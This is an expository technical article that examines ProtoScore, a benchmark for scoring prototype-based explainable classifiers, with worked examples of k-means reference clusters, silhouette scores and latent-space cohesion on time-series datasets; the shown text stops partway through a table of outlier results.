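# Scoring prototype-based explanations from clusters in latent space

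## Prototype models and what their explanations are scored on

A prototype-based classifier is a machine-learning model that explains its decisions by pointing to representative examples, called prototypes. Given a recording of a heartbeat, such a model outputs a label, such as "abnormal", along with a typical abnormal heartbeat that the recording resembles. The approach is part of explainable AI, a field that tries to make the workings of machine-learning models understandable to people. The most common explanations in that field rate the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, by how much each contributed to the decision. Prototype-based explanations instead compare the input with a known case, which is closer to how a doctor or a birdwatcher would explain a judgment.

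A prototype may resemble nothing in the data or duplicate another prototype, and a whole set of prototypes may miss a large group of cases. Researchers have often argued that their prototypes are good by showing a few examples that look right. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third of them evaluated the method only with such examples, and 22% ran a study with human subjects. User studies take time and money, so *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) proposed ProtoScore, a benchmark that scores a trained prototype model automatically. It is meant to weed out weak models before a user study, not to replace the study. Nearly all of its scores use distances inside the model.

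### One input, from encoder to explanation

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design that ProtoScore treats as typical. In one example, the input is a grey image of a handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels. An encoder, a stack of neural-network layers, compresses the image's 784 pixel values into 40 numbers, called its embedding. One can read these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a 40-dimensional space, called the latent space.

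The model also stores 15 prototypes, each a list of 40 numbers and so a point in the same space. They start at random positions and move during training. For a new image, the model computes the squared distance from the embedding to every prototype, forms a weighted sum of the 15 distances for each of the ten digits, and converts the ten sums into probabilities. If each digit had one prototype and the weights simply scored the digit by closeness to it, the model would always choose the class of the nearest prototype. With learned weights, all 15 distances contribute to the result. The explanation "This is a six because it resembles that six" therefore slightly simplifies what the network computes, though the simplification is fair when a few short distances dominate.

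Each prototype is a list of 40 numbers that people can't interpret, so a decoder turns it into an image. The decoder is trained together with the encoder to rebuild images from their embeddings. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of an unseen 6 that the network classifies correctly because it resembles three prototypes, all of which decode to handwritten sixes. The explanations barely reduce accuracy on this easy dataset, where the network classifies 99.22% of test images correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar size.

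Two terms in the training objective keep the prototypes honest. In plain notation, with squared distances throughout:

R₁ = average, over all prototypes, of the distance to the nearest embedding

R₂ = average, over all embeddings, of the distance to the nearest prototype

R₁ and R₂ look almost alike, but neither can replace the other, so training lowers both. If all 15 prototypes matched the encoding of the same picture of a seven, R₁ would be zero, but R₂ would be large because every other digit would be far from any prototype. R₂ can be small even when a spare prototype lies far from every encoded training image and decodes to a smudge, but R₁ penalises that prototype.

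"Distance" here means Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. Monke and colleagues chose it for ProtoScore because points in a cluster should be near one another, and cosine distance, the usual alternative, compares only the directions in which points lie from the origin. For example, the points (1, 1) and (10, 10) have a cosine distance of zero but are about 12.7 apart in a straight line. The drawback is that Euclidean distance, unlike cosine distance, changes with the scale of the latent space.

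### ProtoPNet and its two losses

Li's decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural photographs. Comparing whole images is also too coarse, because a bird's head may resemble one familiar case and its wing another. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) dealt with both problems in ProtoPNet, the network that popularized part-prototypes, which each stand for a piece of an input, such as a beak.

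ProtoPNet's encoder turns a bird photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector that describes one patch of the picture. A prototype is a vector of the same size. The model measures the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a very small number. The similarity is large when d is near zero and approaches zero as d grows. The prototype's score is the highest of the 49 similarities. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototypical head of that species and 4.392 against a prototypical wing. A weighted sum of such scores determines the class. The network has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 species.

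Chen and colleagues use a projection step instead of a decoder. Partway through training, they move every prototype onto the nearest patch embedding from a training image of the same class, so the prototype has exactly the same coordinates as that embedding. The user then sees the corresponding image patch.

Before the projection, two losses arrange the latent space. The cluster loss takes each training image, finds the shortest squared distance between any of its patches and any prototype of its own class, and averages the result over all images:

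cluster loss = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over patches z of image i and prototypes p of its class

The separation loss does the same with the prototypes of all other classes and puts a minus sign in front:

separation loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over patches z of image i and prototypes p of other classes

Suppose an image has a patch at squared distance 0.4 from a prototype of its own species, and its smallest squared distance to any prototype of another species is 2.5. The image adds 0.4 to the first sum and −2.5 to the second. Training lowers both numbers, which pulls the patch towards prototypes of its own species and pushes it away from the others.

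Testing whether the data lie close to the prototypes and the classes lie far apart measures very nearly what the model was trained to achieve. A high score is therefore good evidence that training worked, but much weaker evidence that a person would find the prototypes apt. The same limitation applies to every score computed from latent distances.

Neither loss keeps two prototypes of the *same* class apart, because one nearby prototype is enough to satisfy the cluster loss. This redundancy occurs in *ProtoTSNet* (2025), which applies part-prototypes to multichannel time series. On a dataset of hand movements, with two prototypes per class, both prototypes of some classes covered essentially the same fragment of the same training recording. ProtoPNet remains a standard test case for evaluators. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) score it and two of its descendants with their library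 QuanProto in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*.

### Twelve properties and nine criteria

Nauta and colleagues collected twelve properties of a good explanation, called the Co-12, which ProtoScore and QuanProto both use as a framework. Six concern content. Correctness is faithfulness to the model, and completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. Consistency means that identical inputs get identical explanations, and continuity means that similar inputs get similar ones. Contrastivity is how well the explanation distinguishes one outcome from another, and covariate complexity is how hard the features in the explanation are to understand. Three properties concern presentation: compactness (size), composition (format) and confidence (whether the explanation carries reliable information about certainty). The last three concern the user: context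 (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (agreement with what the user already knows) and controllability (whether the user can steer or correct the explanation).

Some of these properties can clearly be scored without human subjects, by counting prototypes, retraining a model and comparing the results, or adding noise to an input and checking whether the explanation changes. Context clearly does need human subjects. Whether the remaining properties need them depends on the data. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) lists ways to compute covariate complexity and coherence from images with labelled parts, such as a bird's beak and wing, and suggests user studies as another option. It also treats the correctness of a part-prototype model's reasoning as given, because the explanation is the calculation itself. The step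 that can go wrong is drawing the prototype as a patch of a real image.

ProtoScore keeps seven of the twelve criteria. Monke and colleagues leave context and coherence to user studies, and drop controllability because current prototype models are static and composition because the way one displays a prototype doesn't depend on the method that found it. They also drop completeness, arguing that prototype models satisfy it by design. They add two criteria of their own, one for how well the prototypes represent the data and one for the latent space itself.

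Several of the nine criteria compare the prototypes with reference clusters, which ProtoScore creates by dividing the embeddings of each class with k-means. The algorithm starts from k initial centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The mean of a cluster is called its centroid and need not be a data point. For example, the centroid of (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 3) is (1, 1).

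| Criterion | Origin | What ProtoScore computes |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Co-12 | Share of inputs that get the same label as their decoded prototype |
| Consistency | Co-12 | Distance between the model's prototypes and those of retrained copies |
| Continuity | Co-12 | Distance between an input's nearest prototype before and after slight noise |
| Contrastivity | Co-12 | Mean distance between prototypes |
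| Covariate complexity | Co-12 | Silhouette of the prototypes (a comparison of closeness to their own cluster and to the next one) |
| Compactness | Co-12 | Number of prototypes, fewer being better |
| Confidence | Co-12 | Mean distance from an embedding to its nearest prototype |
| Input completeness | Added, for representativeness | Share of reference clusters with a prototype near the centroid |
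| Cohesion of latent space | Added, for the latent space | Silhouette of the reference clusters |

Compactness is the only score that doesn't use latent distances. Correctness compares labels, but it still needs distances to match prototypes to inputs. Confidence is similar to Li's R₂ without the squaring, and its name overstates what it measures. Nauta and colleagues had probability information in mind, but Monke and colleagues use distance as a proxy, arguing that the nearest prototype determines the class. This is strictly true only in the special case of Li's network with one prototype per class.

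### Two premises, and the prototypes they shut out

ProtoScore assumes that each prototype is, or closely resembles, a data point, and that the set of prototypes represents the whole dataset. R₁ and R₂ have the same aims. Li and colleagues had already included both properties in their definition of "prototype", while noting that other researchers use the word for points that need not resemble any real observation. The scores depend on both assumptions, since distance from a centroid is a defect only if prototypes should lie where the data are.

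Some methods deliberately place prototypes near the decision boundary, the border in latent space where the predicted class changes. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2024) describes a network by Wang and colleagues that learns two sets of prototypes. Its "trivial" prototypes are typical of their class and lie far from those of other classes, while its "support" prototypes lie close to the boundary. The network bases its final classification on similarity to both sets. Monke and colleagues exclude methods that optimise prototypes for closeness to the boundary, because such prototypes don't represent the dataset.

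The exclusion is consistent with the premises, but it means the benchmark doesn't test whether central prototypes explain better than borderline ones. A cardiologist may learn more from an abnormal heartbeat that almost passes for normal than from an average one, but the borderline heartbeat would score lower on ProtoScore because it lies far from its centroid and close to the other class. The scores are built on the assumption that central prototypes explain better, so they cannot be used to argue for it.

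### MAP, MSP and the test data

Monke and colleagues try out the benchmark on two methods for time series, and the two arrive at their prototypes quite differently.

MSP, short for model-specific prototypes, comes from Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*. It adds a diversity penalty to the objective of Li's network. Gee and colleagues had found that where classes overlap, the learned prototypes drift to the outer edge of the data and become "archetypes", which are extreme rather than typical cases. The penalty is the reciprocal of the logarithm of the average squared distance between closest prototypes, and is meant to be larger when prototypes are crowded together. As printed, the formula does this only while the average stays above 1, because below that the logarithm is negative and the penalty changes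 sign. On heartbeats of preterm infants, the strongest penalty in their results raised accuracy from 92.1% to 93.1% and made the prototypes more varied. On breathing data, the same setting gave 80.2%, against 81.4% without the penalty, a difference well within the variation between runs. R₁ draws the prototypes towards the data, but MSP has no projection step to fix them there.

*Example or Prototype?* (Obermair, Fuchs and colleagues, 2022) introduces MAP (model-agnostic prototypes), which explains an already trained classifier. A separate autoencoder learns to reconstruct the inputs so that the classifier gives each reconstruction the same label as the original. A further loss term keeps the prototypes from pointing in similar directions. The prototypes are the k-means centres of the autoencoder's latent space, and the decoder turns them into signals a person can look at.

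ProtoScore judges prototypes against k-means centroids, and MAP's prototypes also come from k-means. The procedures differ somewhat, because ProtoScore runs k-means separately for each class and picks its own number of clusters, but MAP surely has an advantage wherever nearness to a centroid counts. The argument for leaving completeness out of the benchmark is sound for MSP, where the explanation is the model. MAP's autoencoder is separate from the classifier it explains, so whether MAP's explanations are complete is an open question, and only the correctness score bears on it.

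All six test datasets contain time series. ECG200 has 200 recordings, each of a single heartbeat, of which 133 are normal and 67 abnormal. Wafer comes from semiconductor manufacturing, and about one in nine of its cases is abnormal. FordA and FordB contain engine noise for fault detection, and FordB's test recordings, unlike its training recordings, come from noisy conditions. StarLightCurve tracks the brightness of stars over time, in three classes. SAWSINE is an artificial dataset that Obermair and colleagues made by embedding four basic signal shapes in noise, so the right prototypes are known in advance. On the five datasets with two classes, Monke and colleagues gave MAP a latent space of 20 dimensions and MSP one of 4.

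## Dividing the embeddings into reference clusters

ProtoScore's reference clusters stand for the different kinds of case in the data. Datasets don't come with such groups marked, so ProtoScore has to build them from the embeddings of the model under test. An error at this stage carries over into the scores that depend on the clusters. Monke and colleagues give the procedure as an algorithm. Up to the clusters, it has four steps:

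1. Run every input through the model's encoder to get its embedding.
2. Sort the embeddings into classes by their true labels, whatever label the model would predict.
3. Within each class, run k-means for every k from 2 to 15 and keep the k with the best silhouette.
4. Compute the centroid of each cluster.

### Eight embeddings on a line

Suppose the latent space has one dimension, so that the arithmetic is easy to follow by hand. Class A has embeddings at 0, 2, 10 and 12, and class B has embeddings at 20, 22, 30 and 32.

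We run k-means on class A with k = 2, starting from centres at 0 and 2. The point at 0 stays with the first centre and the other three go to the second, which moves to their mean, 8. The point at 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it switches. The centres move to 1 and 11, and after that nothing changes. Class B splits in the same way, so the four reference clusters are {0, 2}, {10, 12}, {20, 22} and {30, 32}, with centroids at 1, 11, 21 and 31.

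K-means can't choose k by itself. Its objective is to minimize the sum of squared distances between points and their centroids, and adding clusters always lowers that sum. For class A, the sum is 104 with one cluster, 4 with two, 2 with three and 0 with four, when every point is its own centroid. Choosing k therefore requires a second measure that doesn't automatically improve as clusters are added.

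### The silhouette and the choice of k

ProtoScore uses the silhouette, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987 as a graphical aid for judging a clustering. For one embedding, let a be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster. Let b be its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, meaning the one for which this mean is smallest. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

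The value is close to 1 when the point lies much nearer to its own cluster than to any other, 0 when the two distances are equal, and negative when the point is nearer, on average, to a cluster it doesn't belong to. Rousseeuw's plot draws the values of each cluster as a shape, hence the name, and the average over all points summarizes the clustering. An analyst can divide one dataset in several ways and pick the division with the highest average. Step 3 does this, whereas ProtoScore's cohesion score compares the latent spaces of different models.

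The point at 0 is 2 away from the only other point in its cluster, so a = 2. Its distances to 10 and 12 average 11, so b = 11 and the silhouette is 9/11, or about 0.82. The point at 2 also has a = 2, but its distances to 10 and 12 average 9, so its silhouette is 7/9, or about 0.78. The table gives the values for all of class A, first with the class on its own, as in step 3, and then with class B present.

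| Embedding | a | b, class A alone | Silhouette, class A alone | b, both classes | Silhouette, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 11 | 9/11 | 11 | 9/11 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 7/9 | 9 | 7/9 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 7/9 | 9 | 7/9 |
| 12 | 2 | 11 | 9/11 | 9 | 7/9 |

In class A, only the silhouette of the point at 12 changes, because its nearest other cluster is {20, 22} when class B is included. Class B is a mirror image of class A. The mean silhouette is 0.80 within either class and 0.79 over all eight points.

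With k = 3, k-means must split one of the pairs in class A. A point alone in its cluster has a silhouette of 0 by convention, so the class mean falls to 0.39 and k = 2 scores higher, as it should.

Monke and colleagues twice describe this step as "minimizing" the silhouette. Minimizing it would choose k = 3 here and break up a good pair. The word is almost certainly a slip, since their algorithm has "optimizing" in the same place, and elsewhere they write that a higher silhouette means better-defined clusters. Anyone who reimplements the benchmark from the text should maximise the silhouette.

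They also describe every metric except continuity as deterministic. For the scores that use clusters, this is true only if k-means starts from the same random positions on every run, because different starting positions can produce different clusters.

### Classes that form a single group

The search starts at k = 2 because the silhouette's b term cannot be computed without a second cluster. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (Zhang, Zhong and Yuan, 2019) leaves the silhouette blank for the same reason wherever k-means ran with one cluster. As a result of this lower limit, ProtoScore always splits a class, even one that forms a single compact group.

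Suppose a class has evenly spaced embeddings at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best available clustering is still {0, 1} and {2, 3}, with a mean silhouette of 0.47. The centroids are at 0.5 and 2.5, so a prototype at 1.5, the middle of the class, would count as representing neither cluster.

Two classes therefore give between four and thirty reference clusters, and the three classes of StarLightCurve give at least six. Monke and colleagues report six clusters for one MAP model on ECG200, which has two classes. The input completeness scores of the other four MAP models on ECG200 are consistent with totals of five, six and seven. Because the clusters come from each model's own embeddings, two models trained on the same data can be scored against different numbers of clusters.

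An obvious fix is to split a class only if its best silhouette passes some threshold. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2020), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, use the traditional cut-off of 0.5, which would correctly keep the class with points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 whole. But their simulations show that this cut-off can also reject a real division. They generated 150 observations in three equal groups that overlapped about as much as groups of patients often do. K-means put most observations in the right group, but the silhouette stayed below 0.5.

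The rule can also fail in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues ran k-means on the heights and weights of 400 men and women, which form one continuous cloud. It split the cloud in two with a silhouette of 0.531. The two clusters matched the sexes only moderately, and nobody looking at the unlabelled data would have divided them. A threshold would probably still be better than splitting every class, but it would need testing on data where the correct number of clusters is sometimes one.

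### Sorting by label before clustering

ProtoScore clusters each class separately, so overlap between classes doesn't affect k-means. If class B in the example moved from 20, 22, 30 and 32 to 1, 3, 11 and 13, it would lie on top of class A, but k-means would still find the same pairs within each class, and the mean silhouette would still be 0.80. Computed over all eight points together, the mean silhouette would drop to −0.25, because half the points would be closer to a cluster of the other class than to the other point in their pair. The overlap therefore doesn't affect the choice of k and can only show up in scores that compare clusters across classes.

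Sorting the embeddings by label before clustering guarantees that each reference cluster has only one label. This matters because a prototype explains why an input belongs to a class, and a cluster that mixed normal and abnormal heartbeats would give no clear standard for judging a prototype of either. However, sorting first assumes that no natural group of embeddings includes more than one class.

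The sorting also uses true labels, so an input that the encoder misplaces stays in its labelled class. If class A gains a fifth member at 21, in the middle of class B, the best k for class A becomes 3, with a mean silhouette of 0.63 against 0.60 for k = 2, and the misplaced point forms its own reference cluster. In a class with hundreds of members, a single misplaced point would more likely join a neighbouring cluster and shift its centroid slightly. In both cases, the encoder's error carries over into the reference clusters used to judge the prototypes.

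### Whether classes are clusters

Classes and clusters may not match, because one class may form several clusters or several classes may share one. ProtoScore accounts for classes that form several clusters by identifying subgroups within each class, but it cannot represent a cluster shared by several classes.

Zhang and colleagues criticized the habit in clustering research of using classification datasets and treating their class labels as the true clusters. In one of their artificial datasets, about 800 points of one class form a single cloud and about 2,200 points of another class form two. K-means with three clusters found the three clouds, with a silhouette of 0.746, compared with 0.608 for two clusters. They then compared both results with the class labels using the adjusted Rand index, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and is near 0 for chance. The two-cluster result scored 1.000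 and the correct three-cluster result 0.499, so someone who relied on the labels would have chosen the worse clustering.

ProtoScore avoids that mistake and would find both clouds of the larger class. But it would also split the smaller class's single cloud in two, producing at least four clusters where there are three.

A second dataset from the same note is harder for ProtoScore. It contains 270 wrist-acceleration recordings of volunteers climbing stairs and 594 of volunteers descending. The descents form two dense regions, one of which overlaps with the climbs. Using the two labels as clusters gives a silhouette of −0.035. K-means with two clusters and no labels reached 0.702 by putting the separate descents in one cluster and everything else in the other. ProtoScore would keep the climbs apart from the overlapping descents and would judge prototypes against at least four clusters.

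The evidence is weaker for the dataset that most resembles ProtoScore's medical one. It describes 310 orthopaedic patients by six measurements, and its "abnormal" label covers two conditions, disk hernia and spondylolisthesis (a slipped vertebra). Zhang and colleagues saw the abnormal patients fall into two regions on a map made with t-SNE, a method for flattening many dimensions into two, and concluded that the class is certainly not one cluster. The map doesn't justify that certainty, because t-SNE can split a single cluster. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) applied t-SNE to three cleanly separated clusters of 50 points. When they set it to consider very small neighbourhoods, each cluster broke into many clumps. Still, the class plausibly has subgroups, since its label covers two conditions, and the abnormal heartbeats in ECG200 may well be a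 similar mixture.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues also describe a case where several labels share a cluster. The dataset has 735 recordings of human activity, each with 561 features and one of six labels. They linked every recording to its near neighbours, weighted the links by closeness, and calculated what share of the weight joined recordings with the same label. The share was 97% for one activity. Two others were mixed with each other, and the remaining three were also mixed together, which suggests three clusters instead of six. ProtoScore would have divided this data into at least twelve clusters.

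To check the idea, they divided the recordings into three groups without using the labels, and the share of link weight within groups rose considerably. This supports the idea less than it seems to, because larger groups contain more of the links almost automatically. Putting all 735 recordings into one group would raise the share to 100%. A companion measure, which is higher when the members of a group are well connected to one another, went down. So the six labels clearly don't form six separate clusters, but three is only a reasonable guess at the number of clusters.

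Overlap also becomes more likely as the number of classes grows. Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance that k round classes of radius r, dropped at random into a square of width w, all stay clear of one another:

p ≈ exp(−2πr²k(k − 1)/w²)

If each radius is a hundredth of the width, the chance is about 94% for 10 classes but only 21% for 50.

These examples all use raw measurements or hand-made features, whereas ProtoScore clusters embeddings. Training an encoder to classify pushes the classes apart, so sorting the embeddings by label may do no harm in a well-trained model. But a benchmark also has to deal with badly trained models, where the classes still overlap. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that underfitted models, which have not learned the patterns in the data, don't form distinct clusters, and that some scores can misleadingly improve as a result.

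### Gaussian mixtures as an alternative

K-means always places the border between two clusters halfway between their centroids, which works for round clusters of similar width. A Gaussian mixture model removes this restriction by treating the data as a blend of several bell-shaped distributions, each with its own centre, spread and share of the points. The usual fitting method alternates between two steps, much like k-means. It computes the probability that each point came from each distribution, then re-estimates the distributions using those probabilities as weights.

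Suppose a class has a narrow group centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and an equally large but wider group centred at 6, with a standard deviation of 3. A new embedding lands at 2.5. K-means with centroids at 0 and 6 would assign it to the narrow group, because 0 is closer. But the embedding is 2.5 standard deviations from the narrow group's centre and only about 1.2 from the wide group's. The mixture model gives the wide group a probability of 79% and the narrow group 21%, so an evaluator can see that the assignment is uncertain.

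Mixture models seem to suit data with overlapping groups. Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend them for bell-shaped groups that partly overlap, or else fuzzy clustering, a relative of k-means that also splits membership between clusters. In their simulations, k-means reliably detected that subgroups existed when the centres were about four standard deviations apart, and fuzzy clustering had more power at separations nearer three. They simulated biomedical studies, not latent spaces, but the comparison doesn't depend on where the data come from.

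A mixture can also have just one component. Analysts usually choose the number of components with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The criterion can compare one component with two, so the embeddings would not have to be split. An evaluator could also fit the mixture to all embeddings at once, without labels, and then count the labels in each component. Components with mixed labels would show where classes overlap, but they would be of little use for judging the prototypes of a single class.

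The main obstacle to fitting a mixture model is the small amount of data. In MAP's 20-dimensional latent space, one component with an unrestricted shape has 230 parameters, 20 for the centre and 210 for the spread, but ECG200 has only 67 abnormal recordings. In MSP's four dimensions, a component has 14 parameters, which is much more manageable. For MAP, one would have to restrict the shapes, for example to spheres, which would remove much of the difference between a mixture and k-means.

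Small classes are a problem for k-means too. Dalmaijer and colleagues advise having 20 to 30 observations for each expected subgroup. By that standard, there are enough abnormal heartbeats for two or three clusters, but ProtoScore tries up to 15, which would leave an average of four to five recordings in each.

### How well the silhouette chooses k

In *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025) compared 26 measures for evaluating a clustering without labels. They generated 16,177 artificial datasets with 2 to 50 known clusters, many with overlap or background noise, and ran eight clustering algorithms on each. Each algorithm produced candidate clusterings with different numbers of clusters, and they used six external measures together to determine which candidate was closest to the known clusters.

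The silhouette picked that candidate in 57.2% of cases, the best result of all 26 measures. The variance ratio criterion, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them, was close behind at 57.1%. On an older collection of 972 datasets with compact, well-separated clusters, the silhouette was right in 79.6% of cases and came fifth.

A wrong pick is less serious if it is nearly as good as the best one, so Simpson and colleagues also checked how closely each measure's ranking of all the candidates followed the external ranking. On the harder datasets, the silhouette had the highest mean correlation, at 0.69 (1 is a perfect match). It also came first for candidates made by k-means, with 0.67, but fifth for Gaussian mixtures, with 0.56, so an evaluator who switched to mixtures should reconsider the silhouette as well. When the true clusters overlapped, its mean correlation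 over all algorithms fell to 0.53.

ProtoScore's pairing of k-means with the silhouette is therefore a sensible default, though it will often choose the wrong k. A further test suggests that it errs more towards too few clusters than too many. Simpson and colleagues took the true clusters and deliberately merged some or split some in two, so that the correct ranking was known without any external measure. The silhouette scored a merged version above the truth in 25% of cases and a split version in 9%, ranking only eleventh and fourteenth among the measures tested. If the same tendency holds in latent space, ProtoScore will sometimes merge a small subgroup, such as a rare kind of abnormal heartbeat, into a larger neighbour, and the scores will not penalise a model that has no prototype for it.

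These figures are probably optimistic for real embeddings. All the artificial clusters were roughly round, the shape that the silhouette favours. Simpson and colleagues also left out the 11.5% of cases in which an algorithm had produced no good candidate. Every dataset had at least two clusters, so the benchmark provides no evidence about compact classes that should not be divided.

They found no measure that was best for every kind of data and algorithm, and they advise using several together. This would add little work to ProtoScore. One could choose k a second time with the variance ratio criterion and recompute the scores wherever the two choices differ.

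## Measuring the cohesion of the latent space

ProtoScore can also use the reference clusters to score the latent space itself. Monke and colleagues call this score the cohesion of latent space, and they include it because prototypes can only be as good as the space they come from. If similar inputs lie far apart, no small set of points can represent them. The score doesn't use the prototypes, so replacing them with random points wouldn't change it.

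### The silhouette at the centroids

The score takes one silhouette per reference cluster, at the centroid μ, and averages over the K clusters:

cohesion = (1/K) Σᵢ s(μᵢ)

Cohesion is the mean silhouette of the centroids, whereas ProtoScore chooses k using the usual mean over data points. In the running example, the first cluster is {0, 2} and its centroid is 1. The centroid is 1 away from both members, so a = 1. It is 9 and 11 away from the members of the next cluster, {10, 12}, so b = 10 and the silhouette is (10 − 1)/10 = 0.90. The other three centroids have the same silhouette, so cohesion is 0.90. The mean over the eight data points is 0.79.

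Most of the gap between the two versions comes from a, the within-cluster distance. The members of a pair are 2 apart, but each is only 1 from the centroid. On average, members are always closer to their centroid than to one another. In a large cluster, they are roughly 1.4 times as far from each other as from the centroid. The distance to the next cluster changes much less, so the centroid version usually gives a higher score for the same data.

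It also leaves out the points near the border between clusters, which matter most. In the evenly spaced class that ProtoScore splits into {0, 1} and {2, 3}, the points at 1 and 2, on either side of the artificial border, have silhouettes of only 0.33, which lowers the mean over all four points to 0.47. At the two centroids, a = 0.5 and b = 2, so the silhouette is 0.75 and a class without subgroups gets a rather good score.

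Every cluster also counts equally, whatever its size. The misplaced embedding at 21, which formed a reference cluster of its own, would therefore determine a fifth of the score. The printed formula is undefined for this cluster, because the centroid coincides with the only member and the definition of a excludes the point itself. The usual convention would give the cluster a score of 0. A program that treated the centroid as an extra point would compute a = 0 and return a score of 1, the maximum, even though the embedding lies in the middle of the wrong class.

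Cohesion can be used to detect overlap between two classes, but not to measure how far apart they are once they no longer overlap. If class B moves on top of class A, to 1, 3, 11 and 13, every centroid is as close to a cluster of the other class as to its own, and cohesion falls from 0.90 to 0. If class B instead moves away to around 1,000, cohesion stays at 0.90, because the nearest other cluster now belongs to the same class.

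### The silhouette of the prototypes

ProtoScore uses the silhouette a second time for covariate complexity, its criterion for how hard the prototypes are to understand. It adds each prototype to its reference cluster and computes the silhouette there. Here is what a prototype of the cluster {0, 2} would score at four positions:

| Position of the prototype | a | b | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
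| 1 (the centroid) | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.57 |
| 6 (halfway to the next cluster) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| −8 (outside the data) | 9 | 19 | 0.53 |

The last row shows a weakness of covariate complexity. A prototype at −8 is 8 away from the nearest embedding and resembles nothing in the data, but it scores nearly as well as the one at 4. This happens because the silhouette compares two distances, and both grow beyond the outer edge of the data. Covariate complexity therefore penalises prototypes that lie between clusters much more than those that lie outside all of them, such as the "archetypes" that Gee and colleagues found at the edge of their data.

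Monke and colleagues link the silhouette score to human understanding by analogy with purity, a common measure of complexity. Purity is the degree to which the inputs closest to a prototype share one concept. They reason that a prototype with a high silhouette score is close to inputs that encode a similar concept and far from the rest. This holds if distance in the latent space reflects how similar the concepts are, which a purity test with labelled concepts would check. They recommend user studies alongside the score.

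Their own results support that advice. The three highest covariate complexity scores, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.80, belong to MSP models on Wafer, SAWSINE and StarLightCurve. These models gave an input and its decoded prototype the same label in only 41%, 50% and 40% of cases. The prototypes lie well inside their clusters, but a user sees only the decoded signals, many of which the model puts in another class.

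### What a score of 0.5 means

Monke and colleagues state that all their metrics run from 0 (poor) to 1 (best). The silhouette runs from −1 to 1, and they don't say how they convert it. The obvious conversion is

rescaled silhouette = (s + 1)/2

which maps −1 to 0, 0 to 0.5 and 1 to 1. That ProtoScore uses it is an inference from the published scores, but the scores fit it well.

The clearest evidence that a cohesion of 0.50 stands for a silhouette of 0 comes from the engine-noise datasets. All nine MAP models on FordA and FordB have a cohesion of 0.50 or 0.51, whether they trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) or for fifty. As a plain silhouette, 0.50 would mean that the average centroid is about twice as far from the next cluster as from its own members. It would be strange for nine models to separate clusters so clearly when an input and its decoded prototype get the same label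 in only 46% to 54% of cases, with just two labels possible. A silhouette of 0 would be consistent with that low agreement. The other datasets also support this reading. Among all 54 models, only one has a cohesion below 0.50, and none has a covariate complexity below 0.50. Plain silhouettes on noisy recordings would surely have fallen below 0.50 more often.

If the inference is right, a model gets a cohesion of 0.5 when its latent space has no usable cluster structure, or when the clusters are tidy but both classes share them, as in the example with class B on top of class A. Differences are also halved, so a step from 0.70 to 0.75 in cohesion is a step of 0.10 in the silhouette. The traditional cut-off for a real clustering, a silhouette of 0.5, corresponds to a cohesion of 0.75. Only six of the 54 models reach it, five of them MSP models on Wafer and SAWSINE. The cut-off is also meant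 for averages over points, which tend to be lower than values at centroids.

The number of dimensions also affects the silhouette. The theoretical reason, which Wang and Ye (2024) give in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, is that under fairly general conditions the distances between random points become nearly equal as dimensions are added. Both a and b are averages of such distances, so their ratio approaches 1 and the silhouette approaches 0, whatever the grouping.

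The effect is already large in twenty dimensions, which is far from that limit. If a class forms a single round, bell-shaped cloud well away from the other class, and k-means cuts it through the middle, the silhouette at the two centroids is about 0.27 in four dimensions and 0.06 in twenty, or 0.63 and 0.53 after rescaling. MSP's four models on FordA used four dimensions and have a cohesion between 0.62 and 0.67. Such scores can arise without any subgroups within the classes, and they don't show that MSP's latent space is better organised than that of MAP, which used twenty dimensions.

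### Outliers that raise the score

Monke and colleagues tested how bad data affects their metrics. They added noise to 3% of the recordings in SAWSINE, then used the altered data to score both the original models and new models trained on it. The table gives the cohesion scores.

| Model | Original data | Outliers in the evaluation only | Outliers in training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
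| MAP 2 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| MAP 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| MAP 4 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| MAP 5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| MSP 1 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| MSP 2 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| MSP 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| MSP 4 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

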